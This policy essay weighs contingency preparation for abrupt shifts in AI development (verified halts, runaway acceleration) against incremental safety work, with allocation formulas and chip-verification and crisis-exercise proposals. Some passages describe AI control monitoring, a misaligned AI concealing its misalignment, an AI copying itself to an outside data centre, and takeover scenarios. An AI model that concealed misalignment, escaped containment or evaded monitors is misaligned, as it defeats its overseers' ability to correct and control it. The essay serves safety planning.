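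Monitoring would have to cover the AI that the leader uses internally, since that AI could be far more capable than anything the leader sells. The leader would also be testing its own systems, so outsiders would have little reason to trust the results unless they could repeat the tests.

The leader would have to protect its weights especially well, because a thief could pass them to a rival overnight. But Barnett and Scher point out that if states restrain each other by threatening sabotage, security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival states to see what was going on. Oversight of chips and data centres could be a safer way to reassure rivals, if the leader agreed to it.

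Laws would have to restrain whoever controlled the AI, which might be the government. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement of its Plan A thinks the United States would probably take over its AI companies if politicians came to believe in superintelligence. Rules written only for private companies would then not cover the main danger. Advocates would need mass campaigns less, and contacts among the leader's staff and the officials who oversee it more.

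### When progress outruns oversight

Under their safety frameworks, AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a warning level. This assumes there is enough time to add the safeguards before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs two months to strengthen its security. If AI takes a year to get from the warning level to the dangerous level, the company has at least seven months to spare. If progress becomes five times as fast, this takes about ten weeks, and AI may pass both levels between two tests. Even weekly testing would leave less than a week to spare, so the company would have to install the safeguards before any warning.

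Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the speed of AI progress also changes what safety research is for. If progress is slow, human researchers can hope to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. If it is fast, AI systems will do most of the safety research in the last few months, and earlier human research matters mainly because it helps people get trustworthy work from those systems. Shlegeris and Greenblatt therefore study AI control, which means measures that prevent a catastrophe even if the AI deliberately tries to get around them. For example, a weaker but trusted model checks what a stronger one does and passes anything suspicious to a human. Control is meant for the first AI systems capable enough to speed up safety research substantially, and they don't expect it to work on superintelligence.

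Kokotajlo doubts that a few months of AI research would be enough. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that a capable misaligned AI might notice its misalignment and hide it until it no longer needed to. Researchers can't learn by trial and error from a failure that becomes visible only when it is too late. He also expects developers to change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could require new safety work. His doubts suggest that control can still protect a period of research but can't guarantee that the period is long enough.

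How long that period lasts depends on political will as well as speed, and Greenblatt's four plans differ mainly in how much will they assume. With the ten years of Plan A, safety researchers could change how developers build AI. In Plan D, which Shlegeris has described as having ten people on the inside, they could add only measures that need few resources and don't delay a release. The risk is higher in plans that assume less will. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under his own team's Plan A, which also relies on international cooperation. That is far more hopeful than the draft roadmap's assessment of Plan C. A sudden acceleration can also push a company from Plan C into Plan D, if its rivals catch up faster than it expected.

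Human monitors would soon fall behind too. Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI researchers, each doing ten days of human work per day. If 500 employees can each review twenty days of that work per day, they will see 1% of the total. Other AI systems would have to check the rest, and people would need to have tested those systems before the acceleration.

Security for model weights can take months or years to build, so it too would have to be ready in advance. A legislature could hardly pass a new law in time, so officials would have to rely on powers they already had. Advocates would have no time to build a movement, and politicians would have to rely on proposals they already knew. Chip and data-centre oversight might still help, because an operator can cut the power without understanding what the AI is doing.

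### If nothing flips

Without a flip, today's projects keep most of their value because researchers can learn from each model before the next one arrives. One plan of this kind, Bumpers, from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, relies on detecting serious misalignment in early AGI, then going back to an earlier stage of training and trying again. Its author doesn't think companies can wait until they fully understand such systems, but thinks they can "muddle through" with a good chance of success.

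Incremental work can also repair weak points in existing plans. *We Need Breadth First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that must all be met for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each has a 90% chance of being met and they are independent, the plan has a 43% chance of working. Raising one condition to 95% increases that to 45%. Instead adding a backup that works 90% of the time when that condition fails increases it to 47%.

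Monitoring would continue to catch misuse and ordinary failures, and company thresholds would leave enough time to respond, if companies used it. Guarding model weights would mostly gain time, since competitors release comparable models within months. Lawmakers could introduce audits and incident reporting gradually, and advocates could spend years winning support for them.

Oversight of computing power would be harder to improve. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in President Biden's former executive order depended on figures that companies reported themselves. Export controls rely on officials being able to find out where chips end up after a sale, but don't give them a way to do so.

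The absence of a flip wouldn't make the world safe. Barnett and Scher call a future of light regulation "extremely unsafe" and doubt that it would last, since governments will want more control as AI becomes important for war and the economy. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worries that even if AI's self-improvement stalls, ordinary competition might still concentrate power in very few hands or leave most people with no influence, and complains that Plan A gives this possibility too little attention. Someone who works on these problems has less reason than an alignment researcher to change plans after a flip.

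### Preparations that keep options open

Some preparations take few resources now but would be very hard to improvise later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some verification methods have to be developed in successive stages, so a project that begins after a catastrophe may finish too late. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a great shock could make even rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, but perhaps only if each could check on the other.

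Legislation can be drafted long before a majority supports it. A draft could give inspectors access to data centres, require companies to register their chips, and protect employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to introduce now, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Kokotajlo also wants governments to hire more people who understand AI, which would be useful in all four situations.

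Officials and companies can agree on triggers in advance. A trigger is an observation, such as a model passing a hacking test or several months of unusually fast progress, that starts a particular response. Both sides should be able to see it, and they should choose it before they know whom it will hurt.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a training run. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed for a halt. They argue that even people who oppose a halt today should want humanity to be able to carry one out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, so the physical part is fairly easy there. Legislators have to decide who may give the order, on what evidence, and when the order expires. Requiring several parties to approve it, as Baker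 and colleagues suggest for enforcement tools, would make abuse harder but would also slow the response.

### Two preparations in detail

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. The technical methods are at different stages of development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents only a schematic design for a device that records network traffic, while *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip.

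Kokotajlo expects the first generation of verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $10–100 million. Baker and colleagues list funding for the research that has to come first among the open challenges, and suggest government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA (the US military's research agency) as possible sources.

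The lead time depends on the method. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years is for devices that inspectors could soon install in data centres. Counters built into the chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years until enough chips have them. If work started in December 2026, the counters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments that expect to need a halt before then should prioritise external devices.

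Software that detects AI training may not be ready to verify a treaty. Ansari reports that it can recognise training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy would cause many false alarms. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, and 100 out of 10,000 computing jobs are forbidden training runs. It would flag 95 of these and also 495 permitted jobs, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. Inspectors would need a second method to examine the flagged jobs.

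A better sign of readiness would be a trial in a working commercial data centre, with experts from both countries trying to hide a forbidden training run. The tool would pass if inspectors caught nearly all the attempts without shutting down honest customers or learning their secrets. Ansari thinks the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has tampered with it, as in nuclear inspections.

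Crisis exercises cost far less. Suppose thirty officials and company employees spend two days on an exercise, at $1,000 per person per day. Their time costs $60,000, and a few months of work by the organisers might bring the total to $150,000. The organisers should be able to prepare the exercise in three to six months. Participants might receive a report on a Friday evening that a company's AI has copied itself to an outside data centre, and then have to find out who can order the data centre to shut down.

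An exercise shows readiness if the participants reach the right person within hours, that person accepts that they have the authority, and the operator knows how to carry out the order. The first attempt will probably fail at least one of these tests, and the organisers should repeat the exercise after fixing the problem. Officials who have practised together in international exercises could also start cooperating sooner under a real agreement. Kokotajlo imagines a US–China agreement working more like the alliance against Hitler, with hundreds of people on both sides in constant contact, than like a treaty that officials sign and leave.

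### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should concentrate on making society resilient, so that it can withstand harm from AI and recover. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure:

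- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and political capacity that effective defences need;
- taking steps that help however AI develops;
- taking steps that help if AI remains under human control.

In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal political process. They think attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands are brittle. The main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the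 restrictions, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan point to computer security as a field where resilience has worked. Automated tools have been better than humans at finding certain software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and governments did not have to ban them. In biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen suspicious orders whether or not the customer used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended today.

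The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change the labour market slowly but disagrees with them about safety. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies restricting what companies may release. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up in every field, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right precisely because AI is so unusual. It argues that slowing down defenders while attackers speed up would be especially dangerous with such a technology.

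Speed is a problem for resilience as well. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can use AI without going through the organisational adoption that a hospital usually needs. They also say the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. If AI progress accelerated as much as the technical route to a flip assumes, thousands of hospitals and power companies would have to improve their defences within months.

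Their 2026 essay is mainly about people who misuse AI. Better software and DNA screening would help against misuse in every situation in the table, and might also hinder a misaligned AI of modest ability. They would help much less against a superintelligence that could get around all of them. People who expect a superintelligence soon therefore need other preparations too, while those who expect AI to remain a tool have little reason to fund them.

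Most of the preparations above are compatible with resilience, because a draft law, an exercise or a tested sensor restricts nobody until somebody uses it. The main conflict is over the authority to stop training. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep extending such powers, and they ask supporters where they would draw the line. An expiry date and approval by several parties would be a reasonable start.

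### Plans that nobody would start

A contingency plan is of little use without a specific trigger, a person responsible and a date, yet people often leave these out because the flip still seems far away. Suppose a team of alignment researchers decides to "move towards control research if AI progress speeds up sharply". Progress could double in speed without obliging any of them to act, because each could regard the latest model as a temporary jump.

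The team could write a more useful plan with the Epoch index, on which Anthropic's public models have been gaining about one point a month. A named researcher would check the best public score on the first working day of each month. If it had risen by six points or more in three months, four of the six researchers would change projects within two weeks. A false alarm might take up a few weeks of their time. On 1 June 2027 the team would review whether the index was still a good measure, since companies may be withholding much better models.

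A simple check is to ask the team members separately what would make them start the plan and who would decide. If their answers differ, the plan isn't ready.

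## Dividing effort between a flip and incremental work

Keeping a contingency plan ready takes time and money that could go into incremental work. How much a planner should spend on the plan depends on the probability q that a flip occurs within the planning period, the leverage a of preparing for it, and the leverage b of incremental work if no flip occurs.

### Deriving the best division

Let x be the share of the budget that goes into preparation. Suppose benefits grow with the square root of effort, so a planner has to spend four times as much to achieve twice as much. Suppose also that preparation is useless without a flip and incremental work is useless after one. If a flip occurs, preparation lowers the probability of catastrophe by a√x, where a is what the whole budget would achieve. If no flip occurs, incremental work lowers it by b√(1 − x). The expected reduction is

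qa√x + (1 − q)b√(1 − x).

At the best division the last dollar does equally well in either use, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving it. Setting the two rates of gain equal gives

qa/(2√x) = (1 − q)b/(2√(1 − x)).

Collecting the x terms on the left and squaring both sides gives

x/(1 − x) = (qa/((1 − q)b))².

If q is 20% and a is three times b, the bracket is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, and its square is 0.5625. The planner should spend 0.5625 ÷ 1.5625, or 36%, on preparation. If a equals b, the share is only 6%. At a q of 37%, the central estimate in the earlier example, preparation should get 26% when a equals b and 76% when a is three times b. Starting from the 6% case, tripling the leverage therefore raises the share more than increasing q to 37% does.

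The 37% is too high for this use. In that example, 367 of 1,000 imagined five-year periods contained a flip, but 55 of those flips killed everyone at once. Preparing for the aftermath could help in only the remaining 312 periods, which lowers the 26% to 20% and the 76% to 69%.

More importantly, the 37% covers three kinds of flip, and preparations for a verified halt may be useless after a runaway acceleration. If each flip needs its own preparations, the same derivation gives each one a share of the budget proportional to (probability × leverage)². In the example, some other political shift came first in 163 periods, runaway research in 122 and a halt in 82, while 633 periods had no flip. With equal leverage, preparations for all three flips together get 11% of the budget, compared with 26% when the planner treats them as one. If preparing has three times the leverage of incremental work,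 they get 52%, compared with 76%. The 26% and 76% figures apply only to preparations that would help after any of the three flips.

The derivation also treats q as fixed, but some spending is meant to change it. The value of a campaign for a verified halt is the increase in the halt's probability times the amount a halt would raise the chance of a good outcome. If the campaign raises the halt's probability from 10% to 11%, and a halt would raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 70%, the campaign adds half a percentage point to that chance. A planner who intends to cause a flip must also subtract the harm done when that intention frightens rivals.

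### Measures that help either way

Some measures, such as better protection of model weights, help with or without a flip. Suppose spending a share z of the budget on them lowers the probability of catastrophe by c√z in either case. The best shares are then proportional to (qa)² for preparation, ((1 − q)b)² for incremental work and c² for the shared measures. If q is 20%, a is three times b and c is half of b, preparation gets 29% of the budget and incremental work gets 51%. The shared measures get the other 20%, even though they are only half as effective as specialised incremental work. If q is 37% instead, their share falls to 13% and the share for preparation rises to 66%.

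A commenter on *broad timelines* expects work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI to remain fairly useful if it arrives later, and work aimed at a later arrival to be less useful if it arrives early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives one reason: researchers who come together for urgent work form a community that can turn to other problems if the emergency doesn't come. It adds that some slow projects need to start now to be useful later, so they can't wait until the urgent work is done.

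### How quickly returns diminish

The square-root relationship between effort and benefits is an assumption. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) instead assumes roughly logarithmic returns, because the difficulty of an unfamiliar problem could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same chance of success.

More generally, if benefits grow with effort raised to the power p, the exponent in the formula changes from 2 to 1/(1 − p). For logarithmic returns, the exponent is 1. The table gives the best share of effort for preparation under three assumptions.

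| Estimates | Logarithm of effort | Square root of effort | Effort to the power 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 20%, a = b | 20% | 6% | 0.1% |
| q = 20%, a = 3b | 43% | 36% | 19% |
| q = 37%, a = b | 37% | 26% | 7% |
| q = 37%, a = 3b | 64% | 76% | 94% |

The planner should split the budget between the two uses when returns diminish quickly, but put nearly all of it into whichever looks better when they hardly diminish. In the second case, a small error in q or a can send most of the budget to the worse use.

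Preparing for a flip can also reach diminishing returns sooner than incremental work. Drafting a law and running a crisis exercise cost little, and a tenth draft of the same law adds almost nothing. If only 10% of the budget can be usefully spent on preparation, the planner should spend no more than that, even if the formula gives 76%.

A small funder should also take into account what others already spend. Suppose other funders spend $95 million on incremental work and $5 million on preparation, and a new funder has $10 million. With q at 20% and a at three times b, preparation should get 36% of the combined $110 million, so the new funder should put all its money into preparation. If a equals b, preparation should get about $6.5 million in total, so the new funder should contribute $1.5 million to it.

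### Where estimates of leverage come from

Forethought's note compares leverage across three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. People who can immediately work on reducing the risk of an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if automation comes early. Money for this work probably has more leverage if automation comes somewhat later, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars within two years.

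The same difference should apply to a sudden acceleration, which would leave little time to hire anyone. An organisation might therefore estimate that a is three times b for its researchers' time but equal to b for its grants. If q is 20%, it would spend 36% of its researchers' time and 6% of its grant money on preparation.

Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more when automation comes by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a few people are less likely to seize power. If this is right, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought calls the note rough, and these figures depend on political judgements, such as how much influence China will have.

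Cotton-Barratt made a similar comparison between preparing for AI that arrives within twenty years and preparing for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that, and asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median respondent thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI. But the median estimates implied that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work on early AI was therefore worth about three times as much as one on late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

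In another version of his model, where present work can attract more work later, the medians favour late AI by about half. The individual estimates differed so widely that using a different person's numbers could reverse the conclusion. In the first version, combining the lowest answers to each question gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the field should prepare for both cases with separate efforts and try to improve the estimates.

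### Can incremental gains ever be enough?

Yudkowsky in effect thinks b is close to zero. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign safety researchers. He said he didn't know, and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", because others would soon build AGI even if the careful companies held back.

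He also doubted that public fear of AI research would help. It might cause a delay of three months or two years, but he asked what the delay would achieve if everybody died at the end of it. Governments might also respond to the fear by building AGI first, believing that theirs would be the good one. A participant replied that public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky said that nobody had controlled that opposition, and that it had also blocked beneficial uses and driven research abroad.

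If b really were zero, the whole budget should go into preparation, however small q was. But Yudkowsky himself says that a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends immediately, because "maybe the horse will sing". The phrase comes from an old joke in which a condemned man gains a year by promising to teach the king's horse to sing. Delay also gives a flip more time to happen. If the chance of a verified halt is 2% a year, two extra years add almost four percentage points to the total chance, and part of that gain should be counted as a benefit of the incremental work that produced the delay.

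*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that incremental success might not last. It grants that early superintelligences are fairly kind, that experiments reveal how they will behave, and that defences stop any AI that tries to take over. It assumes only that nobody fully solves alignment. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, so those that grab the most resources multiply fastest. Once they have used up the solar system's free resources, competition selects against kindness to slow, weak humans. The essay guesses that most biological humans die or die out within 10 to 80 years.

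The essay illustrates how this might feel with an example from Factorio, a game about building an industrial base on an inhabited planet. Its author tried hard not to harm the natives, but the only oil he could find was in the middle of their territory, and he noticed how convenient it would be if they were gone. He eventually found oil elsewhere. A game is weak evidence about AI, but the essay also cites real empires that were made up of ordinary humans and still treated weaker peoples badly.

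We can include this worry in the formula by counting only the gains that last. Suppose 20% of the futures saved by incremental work stay good, compared with 50% of those saved by a flip, because the flip allows time for deeper alignment research. This multiplies a/b by 2.5. At a q of 20%, the share for preparation rises from 6% to 28% if leverage was equal before this adjustment. A flip that only delays the same competition would not get this increase.

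The essay acknowledges great uncertainty, and one reader prefers to muddle through. Somebody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen trains but not all their consequences, and a detailed plan to manage those consequences could have made matters worse. The reader has seen no convincing alternative to muddling through, though he doesn't claim it will probably work. His objection is fair against planning the distant future in detail, but weaker against building safeguards early, since people could adjust them as they learned more.

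### Small gains and huge stakes

Incremental gains can add up. If ten projects each remove 5% of the remaining risk, a 50% risk falls to about 30%, and ten more projects bring it down to about 18%. No single project changes the best strategy, but together they might do more good than many flips would. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, a funder and strategist, argues for a playbook of measures that each improve the odds, rather than a single plan. He thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort devoted to safety hardly grows. Starting a company, by contrast, requires a plan because doing nothing is sure to fail.

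Whether such gains last depends on how long the danger continues. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% per decade for a century. The chance of surviving the century is then 35%. Halving the risk in one decade raises that chance only to 37%, while halving it in every decade raises it to 60%. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations that confuse the risk in one period with the total over all periods, or ignore other dangers that would remain. Correcting these mistakes makes reducing existential risk much less valuable than the leading estimates imply. The correction applies equally to a flip that removes the danger for only a few years.

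When leverage is a guess, an unlikely scenario can also have a large effect on the budget. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 90% chance that preparing for a flip has the same leverage as incremental work and a 10% chance that it has 21 times as much. The average is three times as much, so at a q of 20% preparation gets 36% of the budget, instead of the 6% it would get if leverage were equal.

If q is only 1% but a is 1,000 times b, the formula gives preparation 99% of the budget. But a is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, so it can't exceed 100 percentage points. If spending the whole budget on incremental work would reduce that probability by five points, a can be at most 20 times b, and preparation for a flip with a 1% chance should get no more than 4% of the budget. When b is tiny, the ratio of a to b is no longer limited in this way, so people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism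 have to be especially careful about scenarios they can barely describe. The limit also disappears if someone multiplies the benefits of the flip by the value of an enormous future and forgets that incremental work could save the same future.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A, which is internationally coordinated, to 75% under Plan E, in which companies make hardly any dedicated effort. He thinks safety work should mainly aim at the less favourable Plans C and D, where people inside AI companies can do a lot. A flip into Plan A would reduce the risk far more than any measure in Plan D, but a planner has to multiply that reduction by the small chance that their own work causes the flip.

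### Preparing for a miracle

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky advised people to prepare for an "unknown miracle", by which he means a pleasant surprise that shows he misunderstood the situation in some way. He can't say what it will be, so preparing for it means improving humanity's position in the world he expects.

His main example is a large machine learning project that trustworthy people could run without publishing the results. He thought that nobody could run one in 2021 and that any lucky discovery about alignment would probably require one. He expected a secret known to 150 employees to leak through friendly conversations or theft, so he wanted companies to let small groups keep discoveries to themselves without losing pay or promotion. A team that could run such a project would be useful after many different surprises, so it belongs with the measures that help either way.

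In April 2022 Yudkowsky added a warning against relying on a convenient but unlikely assumption. He said people argue that a scheme has to work because otherwise everyone is doomed, and then plan as if it will. They do the same when the next unpleasant fact turns up. After four such assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of less than 1%. He thinks the schemes are also often harmful, because their inventors dismiss every objection by insisting that the scheme has to work.

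In the same essay he proposed measuring progress by humanity's log odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds counts as one bit. Moving the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as moving them from 1:1 to 2:1. This can encourage people who think the situation is nearly hopeless, but adding up bits scenario by scenario would mislead a planner. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% in one scenario counts as one bit. Another that raises it from 50% to 60% in an equally likely scenario counts as only 0.58 bits, although it adds a hundred times as much to the overall chance of survival. Yudkowsky avoids this mistake by applying the measure to humanity's overall odds.

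*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is a reply by Jeffrey Ladish, who found Yudkowsky's talk of dying with dignity demotivating. He compares the situation to the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if one of them will come. Ladish agrees that planners shouldn't assume a convenient miracle, and says they may have to spend most of their time looking for outs.

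Commenters objected that Magic players know which cards are in their deck, but planners don't know all their outs. A drastic plan built around one out could therefore destroy others that nobody has noticed. One commenter noted that the out might be that the next few turns go better than expected. In that case ordinary good play is best, which here means incremental work.

Given this objection, the planner should budget under x in the formula for a flip they can name, with a trigger and a lead time, and fund the shared measures for surprises that nobody can name. The planner would be double counting if they raised q because something unforeseen might happen and then spent the extra money on one favourite scenario.

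### Would small accidents help?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that incremental work may make a useful flip less likely. As Sterri and Skjelbred summarise the argument in *Automation and Its Discontents*, humanity may need a permanent ban on research into advanced AI to survive. People are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do harm, and safety measures prevent the accidents that would persuade them. It might therefore be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban.

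In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reach a similar conclusion without relying on politics. They imagine a rock climber, four feet above the ground and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would make her injuries worse. Similarly, if a serious AI failure is certain, safety measures that postpone it until AI is more powerful make it worse.

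One reply is that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues think this unlikely because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and preventing harm takes much more precision than causing it. Another reply is that people could limit the damage from failures instead of preventing them. They concede that this sometimes works. For example, handles on a cliff might help a climber go higher and also let her slow her fall. But they doubt that anyone could contain the damage from a very powerful AI, and deaths are irreversible.

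A third reply is that the first accident isn't all that matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town and then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack much larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they say that AI may be different because an early disaster could lead people to prevent a later one.

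The chalk argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If a small failure is certain without safety measures, and the measures replace it with a 15% chance of a failure five times as bad, expected damage falls by a quarter. If failure is certain at every level, the best response is to stop the climb, and withholding chalk does not stop it.

The two arguments also depend on accidents of different sizes. In the chalk argument, an early accident is better because it is small, while an accident that leads to a ban has to be large enough to frighten governments. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that companies would describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, whereas a huge one might come too late. A deceptive AI might give no warning at all. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come. Campaigners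 who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility afterwards.

Sterri and Skjelbred themselves suggest using anger about jobs lost to AI. Unemployment is harder to explain away than an accident, and labour unions already know how to organise. In the short run this might mean opposing policies that slow automation, so that workers feel the effects soon enough to resist. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this could produce an authoritarian backlash and more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan might also backfire if the public found out about it. This is much the same problem that makes a pivotal act dangerous to plan, and the proposal doesn't solve it well.

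A planner can estimate how much the lost warning shots matter. Suppose incremental work directly lowers the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points but also lowers the chance of a warning shot from 40% to 20%, and that one warning shot in ten leads to a political shift that would lower the probability of catastrophe by 30 points. Losing those warning shots then raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 × 0.1 × 30, or 0.6 points, so the work still lowers it by 1.4 points overall. The work would do net harm only if more than a third of warning shots led to such a shift. The Hugging Face breach has not led to one yet. It happened even though OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained, so planners don't have to stop preventing accidents to get warning shots.

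### If the estimates can't be trusted

So far the planner has maximised expected value, which makes full use of q, a and b but depends on estimating them roughly correctly. The next table assumes square-root returns and shows how much of the achievable benefit a planner loses by dividing effort to suit one set of estimates when another is correct.

| Share for preparation | q = 20%, a = b | q = 20%, a = 3b | q = 37%, a = b | q = 37%, a = 3b |
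|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0% | 8% | 4% | 31% |
| 26% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 13% |
| 36% | 8% | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| 76% | 31% | 8% | 13% | 0% |

A planner who can't choose between the four columns should spend about 36%, which never loses more than about 8% of the benefit. Minimising the worst loss is called minimising regret. To do this, the planner has to decide which columns to include, but not how likely each one is. Moderate errors lose little of the benefit, and only the extreme divisions can lose almost a third.

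Minimising regret is a sensible way to choose between uncertain estimates of q, but it works worse if the planner applies it directly to the two outcomes, a flip or no flip, because it then ignores q. The share with the smallest possible regret is 50% when a equals b and 71% when a is three times b, whatever the value of q. When a equals b, the planner would therefore spend half the budget on a flip even if its chance were one in a million.

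A planner can also look for a division that does tolerably well in every situation. With square-root returns, a quarter of the budget achieves half of what the whole would. Giving preparation between 25% and 75% of the budget therefore provides at least half of the possible benefit whether or not a flip occurs. If q is 20% and a equals b, raising preparation from 6% to 25% lowers the expected benefit by about 4%. The planner gives up little to avoid being almost unprepared, provided the flip is likely enough to be worth planning for.

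Robustness also depends on what the money buys. *We Need Breadth First AI Safety Plans* recommends plans with several routes to success, so that no single failure is fatal. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, there is a 66% chance that at least one does. A budget that puts 36% into preparation isn't robust if that 36% all goes to one treaty proposal and the rest of the budget goes to one technique for aligning models.

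The best procedure for most planners is probably to calculate the expected-value share across the whole range of estimates they find credible, discard divisions that do very badly anywhere in that range, and fund shared measures first. They should still choose among the remaining divisions by expected value, because otherwise they could justify almost anything by adding another frightening scenario.

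### Working backwards to q

People often decide what they want to work on and then choose a value of q, the probability of a flip, that justifies it. Someone who likes drafting treaties can settle on 60%, and someone who likes testing models can settle on 2%. Forecasts differ so much that both can find experts to quote. They can do this without being dishonest, because preferring a kind of work makes the arguments for it seem more familiar.

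Reversing the formula shows which q a budget implies:

q/(1 − q) = (b/a) × √(x/(1 − x)).

An organisation that spends 80% on preparing for a flip and thinks that a equals b is acting as if q were 67%. If its published estimate of q is 20%, it should explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as other funders neglecting preparation.

The clearest sign of this mistake is that q changes whenever another estimate does, while the budget stays the same. Suppose a team spends 76% on preparation, which is right if q is 37% and a is three times b. A reviewer then persuades the team that a is only equal to b, so the share should fall to 26%. If the team instead finds new reasons to raise q to 64%, the value that keeps the share at 76%, it chose the budget first. This mistake is harder to make if someone whose job doesn't depend on the answer writes down q before anyone estimates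 leverage.
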